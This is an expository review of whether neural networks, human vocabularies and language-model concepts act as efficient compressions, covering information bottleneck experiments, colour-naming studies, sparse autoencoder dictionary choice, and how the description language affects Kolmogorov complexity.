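Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the proposal on a problem small enough to enumerate. Each input was 12 bits representing 12 points on a sphere, which gave 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. The label, 0 or 1, followed a rule that treated rotated versions of a pattern alike and so divided the inputs into 64 groups. A summary of at most 6 bits could therefore keep everything relevant to the label. A little randomness in the labels reduced the information an input gave about its label to 0.99 bits.

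The main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Almost all the neurons used tanh, a function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. To estimate information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They trained the network 50 times, each time with different random starting weights and a different random selection of the inputs.

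In the *fitting phase*, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the *compression phase*, which lasted for most of the roughly 10,000 epochs, they slowly lost information about the input. When the training data contained 85% of the inputs, the layers mostly continued to gain information about the label during the compression phase.

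Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual training method, a small random batch of examples determines each change to the weights. Until about epoch 350 the changes were similar from batch to batch. After that they were mostly noise, so the weights wandered at random among settings that kept the training error low. They argued that this wandering removes information that a layer doesn't need, and they believed that the compression "is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

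They also reported that the trained layers lay very close to the bottleneck curve and satisfied its equations, with β falling from layer to layer. Closeness to the curve does not by itself show that a layer has compressed its input, because the curve is flat once a summary contains all the available information about the label. A layer that copied the input would also lie on the curve, at 12 bits. The match with the equations is better evidence, but it depends on the binned estimates.

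Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also found a case in which compression did harm. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost a lot of information about the label during the compression phase, and they blamed the overfitting largely on compression. They asked whether their findings would hold for larger networks and real problems. For the MNIST digits, they measured only the noise in the weight changes, found the same transition, and inferred that compression would follow.

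### A different activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested three claims: that training has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that random batches cause compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general.

They first reproduced the original result with the original code. Then they replaced tanh with *ReLU*, a widely used function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In every ReLU layer, information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on MNIST with a larger network and a different way of estimating information, although that was a single training run.

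A single neuron shows why the activation function matters. Suppose the input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. The highest of the 30 bins contains every activation above 0.933, or every weighted input above about 1.68. With a weight of 1, about 9% of inputs land in the highest or lowest bin, and the binned activation gives about 4.9 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 10, about 87% land in those two bins, and the information falls to about 2 bits. It approaches 1 bit as the weight grows further, because nearly every input then lands in one of the two bins, depending on its sign.

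ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the positive activations over more bins and the information keeps growing. Networks usually start with small weights and need larger ones to compute most useful functions. On this account, a tanh network compresses because its neurons reach the flat ends of tanh, whether or not the lost information is irrelevant.

Saxe and colleagues then compared compression with performance on new data. They included *linear* networks, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function, because these allow exact calculations if each layer is assumed to have a fixed amount of noise. Networks that compressed performed well in some cases and poorly in others, and so did networks that did not compress.

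| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network in the original experiment | tanh network trained on 30% of the inputs |
| Didn't compress | ReLU network, and a linear network | Linear network with as many examples as inputs |

To test whether compression depends on randomness in training, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at every step instead of on random batches. The tanh networks compressed just as much. The transition to noisy weight changes also occurred in networks that never compressed, including those trained on MNIST, so the 2017 MNIST evidence doesn't support the inference that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew from it.

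Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering may produce widely varying weights across many training runs, but it doesn't follow that the weights from any one run will leave us uncertain about which input produced a given activation.

### Why the measurement decides the result

The true mutual information between a network's activations and its input is usually either infinite or constant. For example, if the input is a real number x and a neuron computes 2x, the exact activation determines every digit of x. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, so the mutual information is infinite.

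With a finite list of inputs, as in the 2017 experiment, the calculation has three steps.

1. A given input always produces the same activations, so there is no uncertainty about T once we know X. The mutual information I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of T.
2. If the starting weights are random and the function never gives two numbers the same output, as with tanh, then 4,096 different inputs will almost certainly produce 4,096 different sets of activations in each layer.
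3. These sets are equally likely, so their entropy is log 4,096, or 12 bits, in every layer and at every epoch.

If information is measured exactly, training can't make such a network compress its inputs at all. The limited precision of computer arithmetic makes little difference. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's own rounding, most layers stayed at 12 bits of information throughout training. Information fell only in the smallest, highest layers of the tanh network, near the very end.

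Coarser bins give a smaller estimate that changes during training. A layer of d neurons with m bins each has m^d possible combinations, so the estimate can't exceed d log₂ m bits. For two neurons, 30 bins each allow at most 9.8 bits, while 100 bins each allow more than the full 12 bits. The position of the bins also matters. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, where the activations of a tanh network accumulate, the compression disappeared from most layers.

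Adding imaginary noise to the activations, the other common remedy, has a similar problem. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 10 and then by 1, and another multiplies it by 1 and then by 10. They compute the same function, so they generalise identically. But if the input comes from a standard normal distribution and we add independent noise from the same distribution to the middle layer, that layer contains about 3.3 bits of information about the input in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

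These estimates therefore measure how widely a layer spreads its activations relative to a bin size or noise level that the researcher chose. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how many bits the network has discarded. Saxe and colleagues suggest that measuring information in the weights instead of the activations might avoid this problem. Estimates of epiplexity for neural networks take a similar approach by counting the bits a network absorbs during training.

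### Replies and better measurements

The argument began on the public website where reviewers discussed the critique before it was published. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, report that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed example and found both phases.

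More experiments didn't settle the matter. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies from a 2020 review of the field. Six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the studies without a compression phase, with a different co-author, on idealised networks of infinite width.

Saturation at both ends of the activation function can't fully explain compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured compression using bins that adjust to the activations. Some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't, depending on their starting weights, and an average over 50 of them showed no distinct phases. Several other functions that don't flatten at both ends also produced compression, though less than tanh.

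In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise into the network itself, so that the information in each layer was finite and a real property of the network. Lorenzen and colleagues report that these networks did compress, and that the cause was clustering. As the activations for different inputs move close together, the noise makes them harder to tell apart. Clustering is connected to abstraction, since a network that puts similar things close together is sorting them into kinds. But most networks used in practice don't contain such noise, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

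Lorenzen and colleagues used *quantized* networks, which round every activation to one of a few values during training. Each layer passes only the rounded values to the next, so counting the combinations of these values gives the exact mutual information.

On the 12-bit problem from 2017, every layer had a fitting phase, and the output layer always had a compression phase. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. In more complex networks with many neurons per layer, the rounded activations still differed for every input, so no information was lost. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw was therefore more than an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't a general feature of training.

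Lorenzen and colleagues accept that they have moved the rounding from the measurement into the network. The choice of rounding may be as arbitrary as the choice of bins, but the move makes a substantial difference because a network can only use the information that survives its own rounding.

*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) defends the theory, but it reports both fitting and compression phases with tanh and sometimes only fitting with ReLU. It adds an auxiliary function to the bottleneck objective so that the theory covers all these cases. The extended theory is compatible with the evidence, but it no longer predicts that ordinary training will compress, which was the striking claim of the 2017 paper.

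### Language models during pre-training

Most of these experiments used small networks that sort inputs into a few classes. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the information plane to language models during *pre-training*, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They treated the text so far as X and the text that follows as Y. They mainly studied the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, because the developers had released copies saved at many points during training.

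Sorting every activation into bins would take too much memory at this scale, so the estimator is coarser. Each layer represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The estimator compares the arrow's direction with 100 random directions and assigns most weight to the closest ones. Averaging these weights over all the tokens in 10,000 samples of web text shows how evenly the layer uses the 100 directions. Repeating this for tokens that share recent context, and subtracting the result from the overall figure, gives an estimate of I(X;T). The same calculation for tokens that share the text that follows gives I(T;Y). Contexts of more than four tokens recur too rarely to use.

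The two larger models first expanded and then compressed, switching as the loss began to level off. The 1-billion model completed the expansion but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum. In Pythia, an older family of models, the smaller model compressed, while the larger one was still expanding near the end of training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs both enough parameters for the complexity of its data and enough data. This post hoc explanation would account for both exceptions.

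Conklin and colleagues used the straight line on which I(T;Y) equals I(X;T) as the optimum, because the bottleneck curve was too hard to compute for such models. They measured how close a model comes to the line by dividing I(T;Y) by I(X;T), and they acknowledge that the true curve may lie below it. Their estimates could also in principle cross the line. A layer's response to a token can depend on 512 tokens of context, but the estimate of I(X;T) covers at most four, so it could be smaller than I(T;Y). Some of the four-token estimates do appear to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

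The compression was also not always the kind the theory describes. When they considered one token at a time, the 7-billion-parameter model lost information about the preceding text and kept its information about the following text. With longer contexts it lost both. Their explanation is that preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. That is plausible, but a network that loses information about the text it is supposed to predict isn't discarding only irrelevant detail.

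Across 47 finished models from six families, those closer to the line did better on average over six benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly). Information about the following text, by itself, had almost no relation to performance (0.08). The best predictor was how much a model's activations differed between answers people preferred and answers they rejected (0.76). What a model's activations distinguish therefore predicted performance better than how efficiently they did it. The models also differ in size, data and training methods, so none of this shows that compression causes good performance. Conklin and colleagues propose using their measure to decide when to stop training, but haven't yet tested this use.

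*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models approach an optimal bottleneck. These models have *residual connections*, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, so a layer can pass on much of its input unchanged. The paper cites several studies that found rich information even in the late layers. This doesn't strictly contradict Conklin and colleagues, because 100 directions are far too few to capture most of that detail.

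### Irrelevant information and learned concepts

Some networks do have the compression phase described in 2017, especially in layers with few neurons or with activation functions like tanh. Large language models show something similar by a much coarser measure. The evidence is mostly against two other claims from 2017, that random batches cause the phase and that networks need it to generalise.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were pure noise. The network's total information about its input didn't fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30. The network was discarding noise, as an abstraction should, without a separate compression phase. A fall in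 total information is therefore a poor test of whether a network is forming abstractions.

The information plane also doesn't show which features a layer has learned. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information partly because reversible transformations don't change it. A layer with one neuron for wheels and another for windows therefore occupies the same point as a layer that scrambles the two reversibly across all its neurons. They concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons may be meaningless, but a more cautious conclusion is that mutual information can't be used to determine whether they are.

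The information bottleneck also ignores the length of a rule. With deterministic labels, it can't distinguish a simple rule about rotations from an arbitrary list of labels, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the labels slightly random. But the randomness helps only if it reflects the rule's simplicity, for instance by making labels less certain near a boundary, so the information about simplicity has to come from outside the bottleneck.

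*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless uses the bottleneck to explain what networks learn. It argues that training drives a model to compress away task-irrelevant information until its representations have a structure like that of natural language, whether it is trained on text or images. This would require much stronger compression than experiments have established. Compression would also have to favour the categories that words express, which the bottleneck alone doesn't ensure when each input determines its label.

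## Are human and machine categories efficient compressions?

Words are abstractions. Someone who calls a scarf "red" leaves out the exact shade, and the listener has to guess it. If good abstractions are efficient compressions, the words people use should come close to the best possible trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Colour words are a good test because colours are easy to measure and researchers have recorded how speakers of many languages name them.

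### Colour words in 111 languages

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats colour naming as an information bottleneck problem. It uses data from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 coloured chips, and similar data for American English. X is the chip the speaker wants to describe, Y is the colour the speaker has in mind, and the summary T is a word. Perception is imprecise, so X doesn't determine Y. Each chip instead stands for a cloud of similar colours in a standard three-dimensional space, where the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look.

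The *complexity* of a vocabulary is I(X;T), the number of bits its words carry about the chips, and its *accuracy* is I(T;Y). A language with a single word for all colours would score 0 on both. Four equally common words with sharp boundaries would have a complexity of 2 bits.

The calculation also depends on how often people need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred this from the naming data. For each language, they took the frequencies at which its words would give the most information about the chips, and averaged these over the languages. They repeatedly estimated the average from four-fifths of the languages and tested it on the rest, so that no language was judged by frequencies fitted to it. They calculated the best vocabulary for 1,500 values of β, starting with a very high value, at which every chip has its own word, and gradually lowering it. These vocabularies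 form a curve that shows the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy that any language could achieve.

Real languages came close to the curve. At each language's best-fitting β, excess complexity and missing accuracy added up to about 0.18 bits on average. Under an earlier theory, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the average gap from that theory's own optimum was 0.70 bits. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, so a bit of accuracy was worth only slightly more than a bit of complexity. At a β of 1 the best vocabulary has a single word, and new categories appear one after another as β rises. Small differences in β therefore account for much of the variation between languages.

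The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average dissimilarity was 0.18, against 0.47 for the earlier theory. But when Zaslavsky and colleagues kept only the most common name for each chip, the two theories did about equally well (0.31 and 0.32). The bottleneck's advantage came from predicting where speakers disagree. Its optimal vocabularies have soft boundaries and leave some regions of colour without a dominant name, as real languages do.

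Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether any sensible vocabulary would lie near the curve by making 39 variants of each language, shifting its whole system of names around the range of hues. Of the real languages, 93% did better than all their variants, and the others did better than most of theirs.

The theory is wrong about the languages with the fewest colour words. As β rises, it predicts a yellow category first, followed by black, white and red, but these languages mainly distinguish black, white and red, with no dominant yellow. The predictions also depend on how often people are assumed to mention each colour. If they mentioned all 330 chips equally often, the average gap would grow only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, but the dissimilarity would rise from 0.18 to 0.39. Knowing how people see colours is therefore nearly enough to show that their vocabularies are efficient, but predicting their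 categories also requires a good estimate of how often they mention each colour.

Studies of other parts of language give similar results. According to *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), the names that Dutch and French speakers give to household containers are nearly optimal, even where speakers are inconsistent. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists further studies, on personal pronouns and on grammatical markers for number and tense.

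### Efficient vocabularies that nobody uses

The shifted variants were weak competitors. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, replicated the result for real languages and then compared those languages with 800 artificial vocabularies. For each vocabulary, they randomly picked three to ten chips as category centres. The farther a chip was from a centre, the less likely it was to get that category's name. They kept only vocabularies with a complexity between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, the range of the surveyed languages.

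All the artificial vocabularies were highly efficient, and they tended to be closer to the curve than the real ones. About 38% of them were clearly unlike any language in the survey, and even these tended to be more efficient than real languages.

This is because the random vocabularies had nearly the right form from the start, since in the bottleneck's own solutions the probability of a name also falls as a chip gets further from what the name typically means. The survey data also include speakers' slips, which probably lower the measured accuracy. But the form does matter. Carlsson and colleagues also divided the chips by hue alone, so that each category ran from the lightest chips to the darkest. A neural network could learn these categories easily, but they were not especially efficient, because they put very light and very dark colours together.

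So something other than efficiency must explain why people use the vocabularies they do. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the explanation is how people pass language on, which they simulated with chains of neural networks. In each generation, a speaker network learned from 300 examples of how the previous speaker had named chips. It then played a game in which a listener network had to identify a chip from its name, with a larger reward for a closer guess.

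The resulting vocabularies were at least as efficient as the random ones and more like human ones. When a chain started from an efficient vocabulary unlike any in the survey, the average dissimilarity to the closest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Most chains with three words ended near real three-word vocabularies, not near the optimal one that the bottleneck predicts. Learning without the game produced vocabularies that were too simple, some with a single word, and the game without later generations produced vocabularies that were too complex.

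Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had already trained pairs of networks on a colour game. The networks balanced accuracy and complexity in a way strikingly similar to human languages, and this result depended on communicating in discrete symbols. But Carlsson and colleagues point out that some of the networks' categories still differed from human ones. Vocabularies that divide colour in many different ways can have the same complexity and accuracy, and so the same position near the curve.

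Near-optimality is therefore good evidence that people's vocabularies respond to a pressure to be both simple and accurate, but it doesn't show that their categories are the only good ones. Two groups with the same colour vision and the same needs could divide colours quite differently and both be almost optimal. Colour is also a favourable case for agreement, because one map of human colour perception can serve for every language. Nobody has an equally good map for concepts like "bird" or "furniture".

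### Concepts in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless ran a related test on such concepts in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. They compared these data with the *embeddings* of more than 40 language models, which are the lists of numbers each model uses to represent words.

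They first grouped each model's embeddings with k-means, which looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's average. The groups agreed fairly well with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Model size mattered little, and BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

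The models did worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, although it was between 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013. However, embedding similarity is only one way to find out what a model represents, and a model might still rank robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked.

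The main comparison was of efficiency. No obvious Y was available, so Shani and colleagues replaced it with a measure of how spread out each category is. Their score, in which lower is better, is

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its category)

where X is the item, C is its category and β is 1. The groups found in the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. They concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve nuance and help them reason flexibly.

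The comparison favours the models because the distances come from their own embeddings, and k-means forms groups that keep those distances small. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 4 and seal at 5. K-means would group the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. Each animal is then 0.5 from the centre of its group, so the average squared distance is 0.25. Two groups of two always have a complexity of 1 bit, which brings the score to 1.25. A person who sorts the animals into birds and mammals groups the robin with the penguin and the bat with the seal. Each animal is then 2 from the centre of its group, so the average squared distance is 4 and the score is 5.

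The person's categories look four times worse because the model's line reflects something other than anatomy, perhaps where the animals live. On a line based on anatomy, the result would be reversed. The models were likely to score better whatever the people were trying to do, though this wasn't guaranteed because k-means ignores the complexity term. In the colour study, by contrast, Zaslavsky and colleagues scored the real and artificial vocabularies on the same map of human perception.

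Shani and colleagues also compared the score with performance on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and found no significant correlation across 13 models (−0.20). They take this as a sign that efficient compression and useful concepts are different things. It could equally mean that the score doesn't measure efficient compression very well.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* repeats the conclusion that language models compress harder than people do. But it also reports that colour terms elicited from language models lie near the same bottleneck optimum as those of human languages. This suggests that part of the difference may come from the choice of measure, though colour is too narrow a domain to establish this for concepts in general.

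### How finely to divide a network's features

Researchers who want to understand a neural network must similarly decide how many categories to divide its activations into. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. The usual training method rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) explain in *Interpretability as Compression* that this favours extremely large dictionaries, in which one reasonable feature may split into many narrow ones.

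They propose to choose the dictionary by minimum description length instead of by counting active features. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, 20 are active on a typical input, and each active feature's strength takes 5 bits to state. Naming a feature takes about 10 bits, so the input takes 20 × 15 = 300 bits. A dictionary with a million features might need only 15 active ones, which looks better by count. But naming each feature takes about 20 bits, so the input takes 15 × 25 = 375 bits. In the extreme case, a dictionary has a separate feature for every possible input and, like the record-only model of the coin tosses, leaves nothing out.

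Ayonrinde and Pearce trained sparse autoencoders on the MNIST handwritten digits and found that features for sizeable line segments were optimal. Dictionaries of memorised digits were too coarse, and dictionaries of small fragments too fine. This is encouraging because people draw digits with strokes, and that fact wasn't built into the method. But the result comes from one simple dataset, and nobody knows in advance what the right features of a large language model are.

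They also argue that, besides being short, a description should let people understand each feature separately and add up the meanings, a condition they call *independent additivity*. A compressed computer file may be very short but fail this condition, because a few bytes from the middle usually mean nothing without the rest. The condition matters to anyone who wants concepts that people can use.

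*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that splits a network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) into components, rather than its activations. It defines the network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of the network's behaviour per data point, over the training data. The method has to estimate which components the network uses on each input, and it minimises an approximation of the description length that is easier to compute.

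Under this definition, the mechanisms depend on the data as well as the network. If a network can handle both English and French but the data contain only English, a separate component for French grammar doesn't shorten the description. Someone who studied the same parameters with French data could therefore divide them differently.

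## Does the structured part depend on the description language?

Two people who compress the same data in different description languages may get different total lengths, and they may also divide the description differently into a model part and a data part. The usual reason for not worrying about this is the *invariance theorem*, which limits how far the totals can differ but constrains the division much less.

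### The invariance theorem

A programming language is universal if it can express every computation. For any two universal languages there is a number C such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where K₁ and K₂ are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this using LISP and Java. Since LISP is universal, some LISP program can run any Java program. Call it the translator, and let p be the shortest Java program that prints x. The translator followed by p is a LISP program that prints x, so

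K_LISP(x) ≤ length of the translator + K_Java(x).

A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, and C is the length of the longer translator. Neither translator depends on x, so C doesn't either.

Half of this argument works for any description that a computer can decode. So the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound on K(x), because a program can consist of the decompressor followed by the file. The descriptions have to be decodable because, if any English phrase counted, "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words" would describe that number in fewer than twenty words.

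Grünwald and Vitányi call the complexity of an object "an intrinsic property" that does not depend on the way of describing it. This holds only up to an additive constant C, so the larger C is, the less useful the theorem is.

### How large the constant can be

C can be arbitrarily large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second computer that prints s if its input is 0 and, if its input starts with 1, runs the rest on the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal, because it can do whatever the first does using programs one bit longer. But the complexity of s drops from about a million bits on the first computer to 1 bit on the second.

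The translators are very unequal. One is a single bit, and the other has to contain s.

The same trick can reverse any comparison of complexity. Suppose x has a complexity of 100 bits and y has 10,000. If a new language uses 0 to mean "print y" and puts a 1 in front of every old program, then y has a complexity of 1 bit and x has 101. With more instructions like this, a language can put any finite list of objects in any order of simplicity.

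No language can make most strings simple, because every language has few short programs. The choice of language also can't change how fast complexity grows in the long run. If a coin lands on 1 a third of the time, the complexity of its record grows by about 0.918 bits per toss in every universal language.

### Structure or background knowledge

In Vitányi's example from astronomy, the laws of gravity belong to the model part of a series of observations. Suppose these laws make up the whole model part and take 5,000 bits, while the data part takes 100,000. (This assumes a limit on computing time, because otherwise the laws could go in the data part under an all-purpose model.) If the description language gains a one-bit instruction that supplies the laws of gravity, the model part falls from 5,000 bits to 1, and the data part stays the same.

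Neither astronomer has made a mistake, since each has the shortest two-part code in their own language. The two models contain the same laws, but gravity is all of the structure in one description and background knowledge in the other.

Building a model into the language as a new instruction makes every other program one bit longer. Naming one model in a library of a million takes about 20 bits, so no language can give every possible regularity a very short description. But 20 bits is very little compared with 5,000. If a language had a large library covering physics, grammar and the shapes of common objects, the model part of most everyday data would consist of a few references to the library.

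### What survives a change of language

The number of members in a set is the same in every description language, but the length of the program that lists them can differ. The choice of language therefore changes the quantities in Kolmogorov's theory only through program length.

| Quantity | Largest change between the two languages |
|---|---|
| Log-size of a model S | none |
| Length of the model part, K(S) | C |
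| Structure function | C along the axis for model complexity |
| Randomness deficiency of x in S | C |
| Optimality deficiency of S | 2C |

The last figure is 2C because changing the language can raise K(S) by up to C and lower K(x) by up to C, and both changes increase the optimality deficiency, K(S) + log |S| − K(x). A sufficient statistic in one language is therefore still sufficient in another if we let its two-part code exceed K(x) by up to 2C more bits.

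Suppose C is 10,000 bits. For the million-bit string from earlier, the shortest two-part code stays near a million bits until the model part reaches 500,000. In the other language the drop comes between 490,000 and 510,000 bits, so the curve keeps about the same shape. For the coin record with 333 ones, the whole curve lies within the first 1,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

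A change of 10,000 bits matters more than the theory's usual error of about log n for any string that could physically exist, because log n reaches 10,000 only when the string has 2^10,000 bits.

As a record gets longer, the choice of description language matters much less for the noise but only slightly less for the structure. A billion tosses of the biased coin take about 918 million bits to describe, so a 10,000-bit change from switching languages is negligible. But the model part of this record, the count of ones, takes only about 30 bits. For ordinary data, the data part grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the model part grows very slowly or stops growing. The invariance theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the noise, which the compression view discards, than for the structure, which it keeps.

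The large features that survive a change of description language belong to strings whose model part takes far more than C bits. With unlimited computing time, these are the exotic strings, whose models contain information about the halting problem. If computing time is limited, ordinary data can also have long models, but the translator must then be fast as well as short.

### The search for a natural language

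Müller's second computer is obviously contrived. One idea for excluding it is to admit only very small machines, whose rules are too short to contain a million random bits. If a universal machine V has a table of rules that takes b bits to write down, an ordinary computer can imitate V with a program of about b bits plus a fixed interpreter. No string can then be much more than b bits simpler on V than on the ordinary computer.

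The limit works only in one direction, because a tiny machine may need very long programs to do ordinary things. Measuring a machine's size also requires a choice of what to count, such as states and symbols or characters in some notation for functions, and any method of counting is itself a language for describing machines.

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil averaged over small machines instead of choosing one. A Turing machine with four states and two symbols has a table of eight entries, each of which can be any of 18 instructions, so there are 18^8, or about 11 billion, such machines. Any of them that halts on a blank tape does so within 107 steps, so it is possible to run them all and discard the ones that never stop. Delahaye and Zenil counted how often the machines produced each string and took the complexity of a string with frequency f to be about log 1/f.

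The experiment relies on a theorem that links complexity to *algorithmic probability*, the chance that a universal computer prints a given string when coin tosses supply its input. Up to a constant, K(x) is the negative log of this probability. The experiment gives definite numbers for strings too short for ordinary compressors, and they match intuition fairly well. But the theorem concerns a universal computer, and its constant again depends on which one is chosen. Giving every table equal weight is also a choice, and the frequencies would change if the tables were written differently.

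*Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (2015) applies a similar idea to cellular automata, estimating their complexity from how often they can imitate one another. It treats the translator's complexity as irrelevant in practice. That is hard to accept for the simplest automata, because their rules take only 8 bits to specify and almost any translator would be longer.

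Müller's own attempt, published in 2010, is the most systematic. His idea is that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The contrived computer becomes the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary computer needs about a million particular bits before it behaves like the contrived one. Müller therefore imagines a random walk among all universal computers. At each step the current computer reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the computer that treats all input the way the current one would now treat further input. If a bit would lead to a computer that isn't universal, the walk takes the other bit.

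If the walk, in the long run, spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would be natural weights. The contrived computer would have a tiny weight, and averaging over all the computers would give each string a complexity that did not depend on the choice of any one computer.

Müller proves that the walk never settles, using a sequence of computers that he compares to a virus. The first reads one bit, the second two bits, the third three, and so on. If all the bits it reads are 0, a computer turns into an ordinary universal computer, so every computer in the sequence is universal. Otherwise it turns into the next in the sequence. The chances of continuing are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Their product, about 0.29, is the probability that a walk starting at the first computer continues along the sequence forever and never comes back.

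The walk does settle if one restricts the set of computers. In Müller's example, a chosen word, such as 0110, resets every computer in the set to one particular universal computer. The walk then returns to that computer often enough for the shares to exist. But the computer gets a weight of at least 1/16 only because someone chose it as the reset target and chose a reset word of four bits.

A second proof explains the failure better. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every computer with a computable rule that pairs each string with exactly one other, such as swapping 0s and 1s. Relabelling doesn't change which computers can imitate which, so a computer and its relabelled version must have the same weight if both are in the set. A string and its relabelled version must then be equally probable. If the set contains all universal computers, every string has infinitely many equally probable relabelled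 versions, so each would need a probability of 0. For any smaller set that works, the relabelled set works just as well, so no set is uniquely natural.

Müller interprets relabelling as renaming the objects that the strings stand for. To assign a complexity to the state of a box of gas, a physicist must first write the state as a string. She could list all the positions and then the velocities, or the reverse, or use any number of other formats, and no physical property of the gas makes one of them the right choice. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail in principle.

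This argument is not a theorem about every possible attempt, but it is hard to get around. Excluding absurd renamings and counting only simple ones does not solve the problem, because calling a renaming simple already requires a language. Researchers have mostly accepted this limitation. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive features of physics from algorithmic probability, begins by fixing an arbitrary universal machine.

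### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty in 1955, without referring to computers. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and among the first 1,000 examined, or blue and examined later. After 500 green emeralds, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emerald 1,001.

Whether "grue" is a more complicated word than "green" depends on the language we start from. In our language, the definition of "grue" includes a number. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue at first, then green) would define "green" as grue for the first 1,000 emeralds and bleen afterwards, so for them the definition of "green" includes a number. If we write 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, changing from our language to theirs flips every symbol after the thousandth,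 which is a renaming of the kind that Müller describes.

| Hypothesis | Length in our language | Length in the grue language |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | short | about 10 bits longer, to state the number 1,000 |
| All emeralds are grue | about 10 bits longer, to state the number 1,000 | short |

Grünwald and Vitányi, like Vereshchagin and Vitányi, say that one can write observations as binary strings in a "theory neutral" way. This is correct up to a constant, but here a constant of about 10 bits determines the prediction.

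The theory does have a partial answer. A language can have a short word for a switch at emerald 1,000, or at emerald 1 billion, but not for a switch at every possible number, because only finitely many hypotheses can have shorter descriptions than "all emeralds are green". So in any language, after enough green emeralds, every hypothesis with a switch still to come has a longer description than "all emeralds are green". For the grue language, this takes a little over 1,000 emeralds. But someone could design a language with a short word for a switch at any given later point, so no amount of evidence is enough for all languages. One therefore has to choose the language before seeing the data, as with the codes in practical MDL.

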